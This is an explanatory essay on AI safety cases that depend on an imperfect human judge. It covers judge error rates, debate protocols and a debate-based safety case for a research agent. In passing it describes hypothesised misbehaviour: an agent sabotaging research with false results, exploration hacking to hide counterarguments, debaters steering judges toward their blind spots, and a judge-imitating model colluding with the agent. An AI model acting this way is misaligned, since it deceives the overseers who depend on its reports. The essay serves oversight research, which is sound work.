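# Safety cases that rest on an imperfect human judge

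## What a safety case is and where a human judge enters it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating ...". *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) repeats this widely cited definition from a British defence standard. Because the argument is tied to a specific use and setting, a case for a model that answers questions in a chat window does not carry over to the same model with write access to a company's servers. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways for decades, and since about 2024 AI companies and government institutes have taken up the idea for the most capable AI models.

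Many AI safety cases depend on a person who reads the model's output, decides which of two models won an argument, or approves an action before it happens. Everyone involved knows that this person is sometimes wrong. The difficulty is explaining how a safety case can be sound when one of its premises is about a fallible judge.

### Why industries adopted safety cases

Early safety laws specified what to build. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required at least two outlets for every seam. Rushby (2015) explains in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that such rules work well against the kinds of accident that prompted them but poorly for new designs. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets the goal, and whoever creates the risk chooses how to meet it and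 has to explain why those measures are enough.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Within a decade, reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%, though other things also changed in those years. Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence for the method is lacking and that industries adopt it largely because it looks sensible. They also warn that it can become a paperwork exercise, a danger that a review raised after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

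Engineers added the explicit argument to safety cases later, because of computers. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design in which computers ran more of the plant, including the emergency shutdown. Safety cases at the time were narratives about the design, and by Rushby's account, engineers had no good way to fit computer systems into them. So they began to require an argument explaining how the evidence met the goals.

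AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" and some of the method from older industries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made them a research agenda in 2024. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a model that already exists, whereas in older industries the case runs from first design to decommissioning. The objection has some force where a case relies on human review, because reviewers who are careful at launch can become less careful as they come to trust the system.

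### Claims, arguments and evidence

Most AI safety case sketches use a notation called "claims, arguments, evidence". A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is anything that bears directly on a claim, such as a test result, a proof or a record. An argument is the reason that some evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim above it. The top-level claim sits at the head of the diagram, and every branch beneath it has to end in evidence.

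Most steps also need a side-claim, which justifies the step itself. Suppose an engineer argues that an aircraft system is safe because it is safe on the ground, in the air and in transition between the two. This step needs the side-claim that the aircraft has no other mode of operation. Leaving out a side-claim can hide a bad inference. Rushby points out that nobody can show that an airplane is safe by showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe.

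Finally there are defeaters. A defeater is a reason which, if true, would make a claim false or leave it without adequate support. Here is a small invented case for an AI agent that writes code for a product:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | The agent puts no harmful change into the product. |
| Argument | Follow the path that a change takes from the agent to the product. |
| Subclaim 1 | Every change waits for a human reviewer, and a rejected change goes no further. |
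| Subclaim 2 | The reviewer rejects every harmful change. |
| Side-claim | The agent has no other way to alter the product. |
| Evidence for subclaim 1 | Repository settings and access logs |
| Evidence for subclaim 2 | A trial in which reviewers looked for planted flaws |
| Defeater for subclaim 2 | Reviewers approve long changes without reading them. |

Subclaim 2 is the judge premise, the claim about how reliable the human is. A defeater can also apply to the argument step. For example, several changes that are each harmless alone might do harm together. The top-level claim could then be false even if both subclaims and the side-claim are true.

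Under the rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim attacked by an open defeater counts as unsupported until someone resolves the defeater, and so does every claim above it, up to the top of the safety case.

Practitioners have generally settled for inductive steps in a safety case, in which the subclaims make the claim likely without guaranteeing it. Rushby argues that the steps from claim to claim should be deductive, so that if all the subclaims are true the claim must be true, and that all the uncertainty should be confined to the bottom of the argument, where evidence supports claims directly. This is because there is no agreed test for a good inductive step, and people who want a system to pass will tend to find the step good enough. Rushby calls the proposal radical and admits that it may not be feasible in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance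 2.0* (2020), a method that several recent reviews of AI safety cases follow, keeps the deductive standard and allows inductive steps only where they are absolutely necessary.

### The jobs a human judge does

Engineers relied on human safeguards long before the current AI models. Habli and colleagues observe that when engineers partly automated tasks such as diagnosis or driving, they assumed a human would oversee the system, and often made that oversight central to reducing risk. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act likewise requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. But the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), has warned that merely including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes.

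The human judge's most familiar job is to review outputs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-written report on one patient. An error the radiologist misses can harm that patient, though a later check may still catch it. Approving actions is harder. An AI agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) treats failure at either step as a normal part of how agents work. The approver has to spot the failure before it takes effect, and some actions are irreversible.

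In training, the model learns from the judge's verdicts as its reward, so a mistake can spread into everything the model does later. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works through a case of this kind. An AI company wants to use a somewhat superhuman agent for research that would take people one to three weeks, but the agent might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. People cannot easily check such research, so during training two AI systems debate whether an answer is right. The debaters narrow their disagreement step by step, and the judge rules only on the small point left at the end, which ought to be easier than the original question.

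Even so, the judge can make mistakes particular to this job. A debater might use a term in different senses in different parts of the argument, and a judge who sees only the last point would not notice. Human time is also scarce, so in the sketch an AI model imitates the human judge. The case then needs one claim about how far the human's judgments are from the truth and another about how far the model's judgments are from the human's.

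The last job is to read the safety case itself and decide whether it justifies release. The assessor's errors are easy to forget because the diagram doesn't show them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that if AI agents take over safety research, people could end up with assessments that are compelling but catastrophically misleading, even when no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Much of that research consists of tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Rushby recommends vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view, which helps to the extent that they don't all share the same blind spot.

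### A premise that is false as written

In the coding agent example, "The reviewer rejects every harmful change" is a universal statement, so a single harmful change that slips through makes it false. The argument is still logically valid, meaning that if its premises were true, its conclusion would have to be true. But a valid argument with a false premise gives no reason to believe its conclusion, even though the product may be free of harmful code for some other reason, perhaps because the agent never writes any.

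The support also does not shrink in proportion to the error. The premise is false whether a reviewer misses one harmful change in a million or one in two. By common sense, the first reviewer is a good safeguard and the second a poor one, but the premise as worded does not distinguish between them.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes a premise of this type. The case is meant to show that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers never intended. One branch of the argument holds that a model would need the stealth of a top human to do so, and it is supported by the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, an outside team (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) looked for the threat modelling and examples that the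 safety case's diagram lists as evidence, but found only a short paragraph of analogy.

The team also searched for counter-examples. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed erroneous code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But one counter-example is enough, and the CrowdStrike outage exceeds that threshold.

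These accidents count against the premise, even though it was about sabotage. If ordinary checks let through a change that was harmful by mistake, they would presumably let through the same change made deliberately.

A better objection is that engineers rely on false statements all the time, since every model simplifies. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) adopts the term "felicitous falsehood" for an idealisation that is "true enough" for the decision at hand, and asks the writers of a safety case to find such statements and show that they qualify. Perhaps "the reviewer catches harmful changes" is one of them. But to show that it is true enough, the writers have to state how often the reviewer fails, on what kinds of change, and how much failure the decision can tolerate, which makes the idealisation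 shorthand for a claim about error.

### Different ways of being wrong

A safety case will go wrong if it treats all of a judge's errors alike. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. If the errors are random, so that each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, then asking the same question three times and taking the majority verdict reduces the error rate to 2.8%. If they are systematic, the judge is wrong about the same tenth of the questions every time, and so is the majority of three verdicts. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post that grew out of the debate sketch, concludes that enough repetition can overcome random errors, but the only way around a systematic error is to ask the judge a different question.

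Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to average out over the course of training and worry only about systematic ones. That is reasonable for training, where the model learns from many verdicts. The same reasoning does not apply to a judge who approves individual actions, because each approval takes effect on its own. If the action is destructive, a mistaken approval does the same harm whether the error was random or systematic.

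A judge can make two kinds of error. A miss is accepting a bad output, and a false alarm is rejecting a good one. The miss rate is the probability that the judge accepts an output given that it is bad, and the false alarm rate is the probability that the judge rejects an output given that it is good. Overall accuracy combines the two and can be badly misleading when bad outputs are rare. Suppose the coding agent submits 1,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time but has a miss rate of 100%. A careful reviewer who catches nine of the ten harmful changes and wrongly rejects 99 of the 990 good ones has a miss rate of only 10%, but is right only 90% of the time.

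*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to separate two factors behind these rates. They are sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell bad outputs from good ones, and response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence. Telling reviewers to be stricter shifts their bias, which lowers the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate. Lowering both rates requires improving the reviewers' sensitivity through training, tools or more time.

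When a judge approves actions, the harm comes from bad actions the judge misses. False alarms take up time and wear down people's patience, which can matter later, when someone proposes loosening the checks. In training, false alarms also do harm because they penalise the model for correct answers.

### Four responses

The writer of a safety case who admits that the judge is fallible can respond in four ways, and can combine them.

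- Weaken the premise until it can be true, for instance by claiming only that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions.
- Make the system tolerate errors, as Buhl and colleagues try to do by confining their research agent to an offline datacentre that is wiped clean after each job.
- Add other safeguards, such as automated monitors or tighter limits on access, so that the top-level claim no longer hangs on the person alone.
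- Accept the remainder openly, which means stating the doubt that is left, assessing the risk it carries and getting the people responsible for the decision to agree to it.

An engineer designing a system to tolerate errors and a decision-maker considering whether to accept them both need some idea of how many there will be.

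## Replacing "the judge is right" with a claim about error rates

Suppose an AI agent submits 10,000 changes to a company's code in a month, and 10 of them contain a serious flaw, such as a bug that would let a stranger read customers' data. A human reviewer decides which changes go into the product, but misses 20% of the seriously flawed ones, so 2 of them get in. In this invented example, the premise "The reviewer rejects every seriously flawed change" is false, so the safety case has to replace it with a claim about the reviewer's error rate.

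### Rewriting the premise

The premise has to specify the judge's task. Rejecting flawed changes could mean reading a change and giving an opinion, or running the code, testing it and tracing what else it affects. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that people who judge AI-written code may be unable to tell from reading it whether it will run. The premise also needs a definition of "serious flaw" precise enough that two engineers who knew all the facts would agree on whether a change had one.

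An error rate is a rate over some population of questions, usually written μ, in which each question counts as often as it occurs. Here μ consists of the changes this agent submits to this product. A reviewer's record on code written by coworkers covers a different population and may be a poor guide, because Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make errors unlike human ones.

The premise should also cover only misses, since false alarms put no flaws into the product. It should give a ceiling instead of an exact figure, because nobody could show that the reviewer misses exactly 20% of flawed changes. "At most 20%" is easier to support because it is true whether the reviewer misses 5% or 19%. A looser ceiling is easier still to support but less useful, and a ceiling of 100% is useless because it is true of any reviewer.

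A judge's error rate also depends on working conditions. In a comment under *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Roger Dearnaley objects that people make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed, stressed or manipulated, and that a realistic theory of error would have to include all of this. He adds that tiredness tends to produce scattered mistakes and manipulation predictable ones. UK AISI also worries that boredom will keep auditors from staying attentive when nearly all the work they see is fine, as in the example where 999 of every 1,000 changes are fine.

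With all of this added, the premise might read: "Reviewers who know this codebase, and who have the test results and at least 20 minutes for each change, accept at most 20% of the seriously flawed changes that this agent submits to this product." This premise can be true, and evidence can count for or against it. To meet its time requirement at 10,000 changes a month, the company would need to pay about 21 full-time reviewers, since one person reviewing everything would have only about a minute per change.

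### Two true percentages

The company could truthfully report that 99.98% of the changes accepted that month were sound, or that one in five serious flaws got through. The reviewer accepted 2 flawed changes, which were 0.02% of the roughly 10,000 accepted changes and 20% of the 10 flawed changes that the agent submitted.

The difference becomes clear when the reviewer or the agent changes. The table's figures are for a reviewer who never rejects a sound change, but the 99.98% figure would be the same with a false alarm rate of 5%.

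| Situation | Flawed changes submitted | Flawed changes accepted | Accepted changes that are sound | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews anything | 10 | 10 | 99.90% | 100% |
| The reviewer in the example | 10 | 2 | 99.98% | 20% |
| The same reviewer, a much worse agent | 1,000 | 200 | 97.8% | 20% |

Most of the 99.98% figure comes from the agent. Without review, 99.90% of the changes would have been sound, and the reviewer adds 0.08 percentage points. If the agent gets worse, the figure falls even if the reviewer is as good as before.

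The 99.98% figure means that a change picked at random from last month's accepted work is very probably fine. This helps someone estimate how much repair work to expect, as long as the agent keeps producing flaws at the same rate. But it is almost no evidence of how well the reviewer works as a safeguard. A safety case usually includes a reviewer because the agent might be worse than it looks, so the relevant figure is the miss rate. If the agent plants one flaw of the ordinary kind, the reviewer has a one in five chance of accepting it.

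The 20% miss rate carries over to an agent that produces more flaws only if the additional flaws are of the same sort. If they are harder to spot, the judge will miss more than 20% of them.

### The claim about an ε-fraction

Researchers on AI debate have expressed the restated premise mathematically. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, which Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute posted in May 2025, starts from a large hypothetical computation. It would reach a safe answer by breaking a hard question into many small ones and asking a human about each. Running it in full would be impractical, so the human answers only the few questions selected through a debate.

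This model treats the human as an oracle, which answers any question without revealing how it reached the answer. The oracle is a function H: X → ΔY, where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over Y. The output is a distribution because people are inconsistent. A reviewer asked on different days whether the same change is safe might say "safe" nine times in ten and "unsafe" once. If the change is safe, the occasional "unsafe" is a random error, but if it is unsafe, the usual "safe" is a systematic error.

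The usual assumption is that the computation gives safe results when the human makes no errors, or only random ones. The post replaces this with a weaker assumption, Claim G, that the human H is wrong with probability at most ε on a question drawn from the distribution μ.

Claim G leaves open which answers are wrong. If the company knew that its reviewers always misjudged encryption code, it could send that code to a specialist without needing any special mathematics. The ε covers the errors that remain after that. An argument that relies on Claim G has to hold wherever those errors are. With 1,000 equally common questions and an ε of 1%, up to 10 answers may be wrong, and the argument has to hold for every possible choice of those 10.

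"Wrong" in Claim G covers both misses and false alarms, so the claim has the same weakness as overall accuracy. In the code example, a reviewer who approves everything unread satisfies it with an ε of 0.1%. Letting μ cover only the flawed changes would fix this, since the careful reviewer's ε would then be 20% and the careless one's 100%. Bounding misses and false alarms separately would also work, and it would fit the suggestion in *Can we trust the judge?* to model the human judge in a debate with signal detection theory.

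The meaning of an error rate also depends on which answers are counted. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) defines a computation as ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most an ε-fraction of the answers it receives are changed. That fraction is taken over the answers the computation actually uses, whereas Claim G's is taken over the whole population μ. Suppose μ contains a million equally common questions and the judge gets 10,000 of them wrong, so that ε is 1%. If an argument relies on the judge's answers to 100 questions, all 100 could be among those 10,000, and every answer would be wrong even though Claim G is true. To get a guarantee about the 100 answers from Claim G, someone has to show that the questions were something like a fair sample from μ.

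### Natural and induced questions

In a debate, the debaters choose which questions reach the human, so those questions are not a fair sample. The post therefore separates two distributions. The natural distribution consists of the questions people normally get, in their normal proportions. The induced distribution consists of the questions that reach the human once the debaters have learned through training to play well.

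A judge can have a low error rate on the natural distribution and still fail completely on the induced one. Suppose that both of the flaws the reviewer missed were timing bugs, which cause harm only when two parts of a program run at the same moment, and that the reviewer never spots a timing bug. Over the month's 10,000 changes, those two misses give an error rate of 0.02%. If two debaters then argue about the agent's changes and learn that the surest way to win is to steer every dispute towards timing, the same reviewer will be wrong every time, even though the 0.02% is still accurate for ordinary work.

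A simple bound limits how much steering can raise the error rate. If no question is more than k times as common in the induced distribution as in the natural one, the error rate on the induced distribution is at most k times ε. With ε at 0.02%, a k of 10 gives a bound of 0.2%, which is still low. A k of 5,000 gives a bound of 100%, which is no guarantee. A factor of 5,000 arises when a kind of question that makes up 2 in 10,000 of the natural distribution becomes the only kind asked.

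Debaters might drift this way without intending to deceive, because a debate narrows towards the points the two sides still dispute, and those are likely to be harder than average. Training can also push them this way. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares the model to a student who learns to write answers that a less intelligent teacher will mark as correct, even when the student knows they are flawed.

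Experiments on debate with human judges come closer to the induced distribution than ordinary accuracy figures do, because somebody is arguing for the wrong answer while the judge decides. Their results so far are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an encouraging result for human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), which put deliberate rhetorical strategies into debates with known answers, reports a less encouraging one. Both could be right, since debate may help people on the average question while a debater trained to win finds the questions on which it doesn't.

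Developers can observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters and recording the questions they ask, which gives it a practical advantage over the natural distribution. The natural distribution may be impossible to write down, since nobody keeps a list of the questions people normally get. But a record of the questions doesn't show how often people answer them correctly, so Claim G remains an assumption on either distribution.

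### An opponent who may overwrite answers

If the errors could be anywhere, one way to test an argument is to let an opponent put them where they would do the most damage. In the post's proposed protocol, a debater called Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and a debater called Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob also picks a rule R that marks certain questions, covering at most an ε-fraction of μ. Whenever the human answers a marked question during the debate, Bob may replace that answer with any other.

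Suppose Alice's statement is false and the human is wrong on no more than an ε-fraction of μ. Then Bob can mark exactly the questions the human gets wrong and correct the answers. The debate now rests on correct answers, so Alice loses. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if there is an argument for the statement that still holds when the answers to any ε-fraction of the questions are wrong.

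The drawback is that some true statements also lose, because the only arguments for them are fragile. A loss for Alice therefore shows only that she did not establish the statement, which may still be true.

Not every statement has an argument this sturdy, as an example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows. An AI agent has done social science research, and one of its claims counts as true if a majority of the correct papers in the field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers. If Alice says that 66 of them support the claim, 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If she says that 50 do, one wrong paper is enough. In the debate protocol that Li and colleagues propose, if Bob points out that Alice's argument is as fragile as the second one, she loses immediately.

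Sturdy arguments are also easier to check. If Alice claims 66 papers support her and the majority is really against the claim, at least a quarter of the 66 must be false, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of exposing her by picking one at random. If each paper's correctness is itself a question that needs breaking down, the chance shrinks with each level. With three levels, Bob still has at least a 1 in 64 chance per debate, so a few hundred repetitions will almost certainly catch a false claim. Checking every branch would mean looking at 99³, or about 970,000, items. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better while it treats human judgment as a black box. However, their proofs assume that the human's final answers are correct, so they don't account for a checker who may be wrong.

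Many safety arguments are delicate because they fail if any one of their subclaims does. For example, a change is free of serious flaws only if every part of it is. Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, which is 4 for the two-thirds majority, however many papers there are, but n for a claim that needs all of n subclaims. The deductive steps that Rushby recommends for safety cases normally need all of their subclaims too. They make the reasoning easy to check, but a single wrong answer from the judge can make the argument fail.

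Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But a majority vote doesn't correct systematic errors that the voters share, and UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* warns that human biases are highly correlated across time and between judges.

### Where the overwriting protocol breaks

The guarantee assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which real debaters don't have. Bob can defend against the judge's errors only by finding them and describing them in a rule short enough to use. If the errors are too scattered for a short rule to capture, Bob can't mark them all. The post tentatively suggests that some meaningful guarantee probably still holds for limited debaters.

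The rule R is hard even to write down, because it has to cover every question anyone could ask. The post therefore uses a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, made after Bob has seen the question under debate. To find out whether R marks a question, the judge's side asks Cliff, and it resets Cliff after each reply so that the replies can't shift during the debate. It also tests Cliff on random questions from μ to check that the marked share stays below ε.

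This makes the rule usable, but Cliff's job is very hard, because Cliff must in effect work out before the debate starts which answers could matter anywhere in it. It would be easier to build the rule during the debate, giving each branch of the argument a share of Bob's allowance. But the same question may come up in different branches, so the allowance can't simply be split between them, and the post leaves this problem open.

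Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment, raised a different worry in the comments. In Dai's example, the human judge is replaced with an oracle that can determine whether any program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The questions that bear on that program are such a tiny fraction of the questions about all possible programs that Bob can overwrite the oracle's answers to every one of them. Alice then cannot win even when she is right.

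The same thing can happen in code review. Let μ cover a million equally common small questions about the company's code, and set ε at 0.1%. Bob may then overwrite 1,000 answers. If the debate over one change depends on 50 questions, Bob can overwrite all of them. This is harsh on Alice, but it follows from Claim G, because a judge who is wrong on 0.1% of a million questions could be wrong on exactly those 50. The company could reduce Bob's allowance by choosing a narrower μ, such as questions about changes to the login system, but it would then need evidence of how well reviewers answer those questions.

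A related problem, which UK AISI still lists as unsolved, is whether a newer form of debate can let one debater block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

### Whether anyone can check ε

Dai's more basic objection was that nobody can measure ε. To count a judge's errors, someone has to know the right answers, and for many important questions there is nothing to check the judge's answers against.

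The code example avoids this difficulty by stating that there were 10 flawed changes. A real company would see only the 8 that the reviewer caught. Its records would look the same if the agent had submitted 8 flawed changes and the reviewer had caught them all (a miss rate of zero), or if it had submitted 40 and the reviewer had missed 32 (a miss rate of 80%). Some of the missed flaws will surface later, when something breaks, but the company can't know how many are left. Planting known flaws is one way it could estimate the miss rate, though that method has its own difficulties.

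Irving replied that developers could choose ε in two ways. First, for some questions, people can get more accurate answers by using more resources, for instance by giving a team of experts much more time. If developers also know μ, which Irving concedes is hard, they can roughly estimate ε by comparing ordinary judgments with the more accurate ones. Second, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, such as safety research, and then lower it a little. Irving said that this second option "isn't amazing".

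Comparing the reviewer's answers with the experts' judgments provides evidence for Claim G, but only about errors the experts don't share. If the whole profession misunderstands timing bugs, the team will agree with the reviewer and the measured error rate will be too low. Tuning ε to the work shows the developers how much error their arguments can tolerate while the system stays useful, but it isn't evidence for Claim G. If they can tolerate a 1% error rate and the reviewer is wrong on 5% of questions, tuning won't reveal the gap. It does give the measurements a target.

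### Using a theory known to be false

The remaining question is what to do where human judgment is known to fail and nobody has anything better. In a discussion with Dai, Irving compared this situation to Newtonian physics. Newton's theory is false, but engineers use it because they know the range of speeds, sizes and energies over which people have tested it. People began to see its limits well before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

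Irving hopes that human judgment can be handled in the same way. Suppose people have theory A, which works within limits, and an AI system has worked out a better theory B that people can't follow or check. A debate may never get them to B, but it may still establish that a question lies outside the range in which A can be trusted. The right output is then "unresolved". This limits what people can get from the system, because they can't use B. That limit is tolerable only if nobody needs B to survive, as they might in a contest with a rival whose AI systems are free to use it.

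Dai did not accept that the limits would be known. The two were mainly discussing philosophical questions, such as how a rational agent should make decisions. Dai argued that on these questions, people can see that their formal theories give wrong answers in some cases but can't say exactly where the theories give right ones. People also tend to adopt mistaken philosophical ideas and are then very hard to talk out of them. Dai asked what would happen if an AI system trained by debate used Newtonian physics in place of human judgment on every physics question, and thought the result would be disastrous, especially if an adversary were present. Irving remained more hopeful but did not rule out the worry.

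The strength of the objection depends on the task. Code review is closer to physics, because a company can test its reviewers on particular languages, lengths of change and types of flaw, write those limits into the premise, and refuse anything outside them or send it to someone else. But the company can only list the types of flaw it has thought of. If the judge has to decide whether a new theory of AI safety is sound, it is hard to say what would correspond to speed or size, so a premise that holds "within the tested range" has no clear range to refer to.

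## How a bounded error rate can support a safety claim

Evidence that a judge is wrong on at most 1% of questions supports a safety claim only if the safety case also explains how the judge's errors lead to errors by the AI system, and how many of those errors it takes to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketch such an argument for a research agent that an AI company trains through debate and then uses internally.

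### The agent and its training

The agent works in an offline datacentre. Developers send it a research question, such as how another AI agent should cache the information it is working with. The agent runs for a fixed period, say 12 hours, then returns something like a research paper. A second copy of the model can't run code and only helps developers plan. That copy needs a similar but separate safety case because it could do harm by persuading people. A further argument has to show that the two copies are no more dangerous together than apart.

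The two debaters in training are copies of the same language model. The judge picks a winner, and the training process makes the winning behaviour more likely. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how debate makes the judge's task smaller. One debater writes a large code change, and the other objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company's live system runs a different version. The judge only has to check which version is installed, which takes far less skill than finding the bug.

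The safety case rests on four key claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers on all but a small fraction ε′ of questions.
3. During deployment, the agent's error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Both ε′ and ε are error rates of the agent. The judge's errors affect the safety case through the claim that good play means correct answers.

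### Learning to play well

Playing well means that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its policy. Buhl and colleagues would accept diminishing returns from training as evidence that it has converged. Showing that it has converged to this equilibrium is harder. Their evidence that ordinary training can find the equilibrium comes from much simpler games, and they call that evidence weak.

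A major worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. For instance, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The judge can't penalise this because the argument never appears in the debate.

Developers therefore need an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up substantial rewards. Nobody knows how to get a robust one. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it was probably already playing close to its best. Another is to let a trusted model make many attempts at each debate and use its best results to estimate how much reward a debater making an honest effort should earn.

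### Flaws that nobody can find

Even a debater that is trying its best may be unable to expose a false argument. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can locate with realistic computing power. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number has factors, but the test doesn't reveal what they are. Alice splits the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, which is so hard that RSA encryption depends on the difficulty. If he challenges a range at random, he will probably pick one that contains no factor, and lose. Arguments like this also arose in earlier debate experiments without anyone designing them.

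In prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind, Alice, the prover, breaks a question into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. She earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and the reward grows with the size of the error. If one subclaim in 100 is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 99% chance of being true. Alice can't identify the one he is badly wrong about, so hiding the flaw earns her almost no reward.

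But Bob can use the same method against honest arguments. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 subclaims to be true, and all of them are. If Bob gives each a 99% chance and treats them as independent, the conclusion's probability falls to 37%, although no single estimate is far off. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small changes to the subclaims' probabilities can't change the conclusion's probability much. It rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful without making it less safe.

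Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that at equilibrium, less than a fraction 5δ of Alice's answers are wrong. The theorem assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim and that her arguments are stable, though each condition may fail on up to a fraction δ/s<sup>d+1</sup> of questions. Here d is the number of levels in the debate, and s measures how sensitive each step is to errors below it (s is 4 for a two-thirds majority). To guarantee at most 1% wrong answers, δ must be 0.2%. With three levels and an s of 4, each condition may then fail on no more than 1 question in 128,000. It is hard to imagine anyone showing that the failure rate is this low for open-ended research.

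An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the current co-authors found and fixed it, and the July 2026 version has the corrected proof. The error matters for the safety case because Buhl and colleagues planned to cite a proof as evidence at this point, and a proof on paper can be wrong. Proof-checking software could reduce that risk.

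In October 2026, Li and colleagues improved on prover-estimator debate with the simpler protocol in which Bob can win by showing that an argument is too fragile. It handles the same class of problems, but its guarantee covers each question. The earlier guarantee holds only on average, so errors can concentrate on particular questions. In the new protocol, honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Both protocols still treat the human's final answer as the truth.

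### The ideal process and its judge

Developers use debate because they can't check most of the agent's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an ideal process, M, which would write out the full tree of possible arguments and counterarguments and ask the judge about the end of every branch. M would be impractical to run. A debate follows only one path through the tree, but its result can still be informative, just as one game of Go between strong players is evidence of who is better.

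The claim that the game rewards correctness then has two parts. Debate must give nearly the same answers as M, which the protocol is meant to ensure, and M's answers must be mostly true. M could fail the second requirement even with a perfect judge, because people know some things only from long experience. For example, a good researcher may be able to tell that a project is promising without being able to prove it in steps.

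M also needs accurate answers at the ends of its branches. The claims about the human judge and about the model that imitates the human each have their own evidence and defeaters:

| Claim | Proposed evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| The human's systematic error, measured against reality, is bounded. | Trial debates, comparison with known answers in fields such as maths, and checks for known biases elsewhere | Accuracy in maths may not carry over to questions without checkable answers. Judges may have biases that nobody knows about. Nobody knows how low the error has to be. |
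| The model's systematic error, measured against the human, is bounded. | Tests showing that the model isn't capable of scheming | The model may misrepresent human judgment on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the agent. The tests may not work on a sufficiently capable model. |

The human's errors and the model's errors in imitating the human can add up. If the human is wrong on 1% of questions and the model disagrees with the human on 1%, the model may be wrong on as many as 2%. More training data from the same human would reduce only the disagreement, and a model that imitated the human perfectly would copy all of the human's biases.

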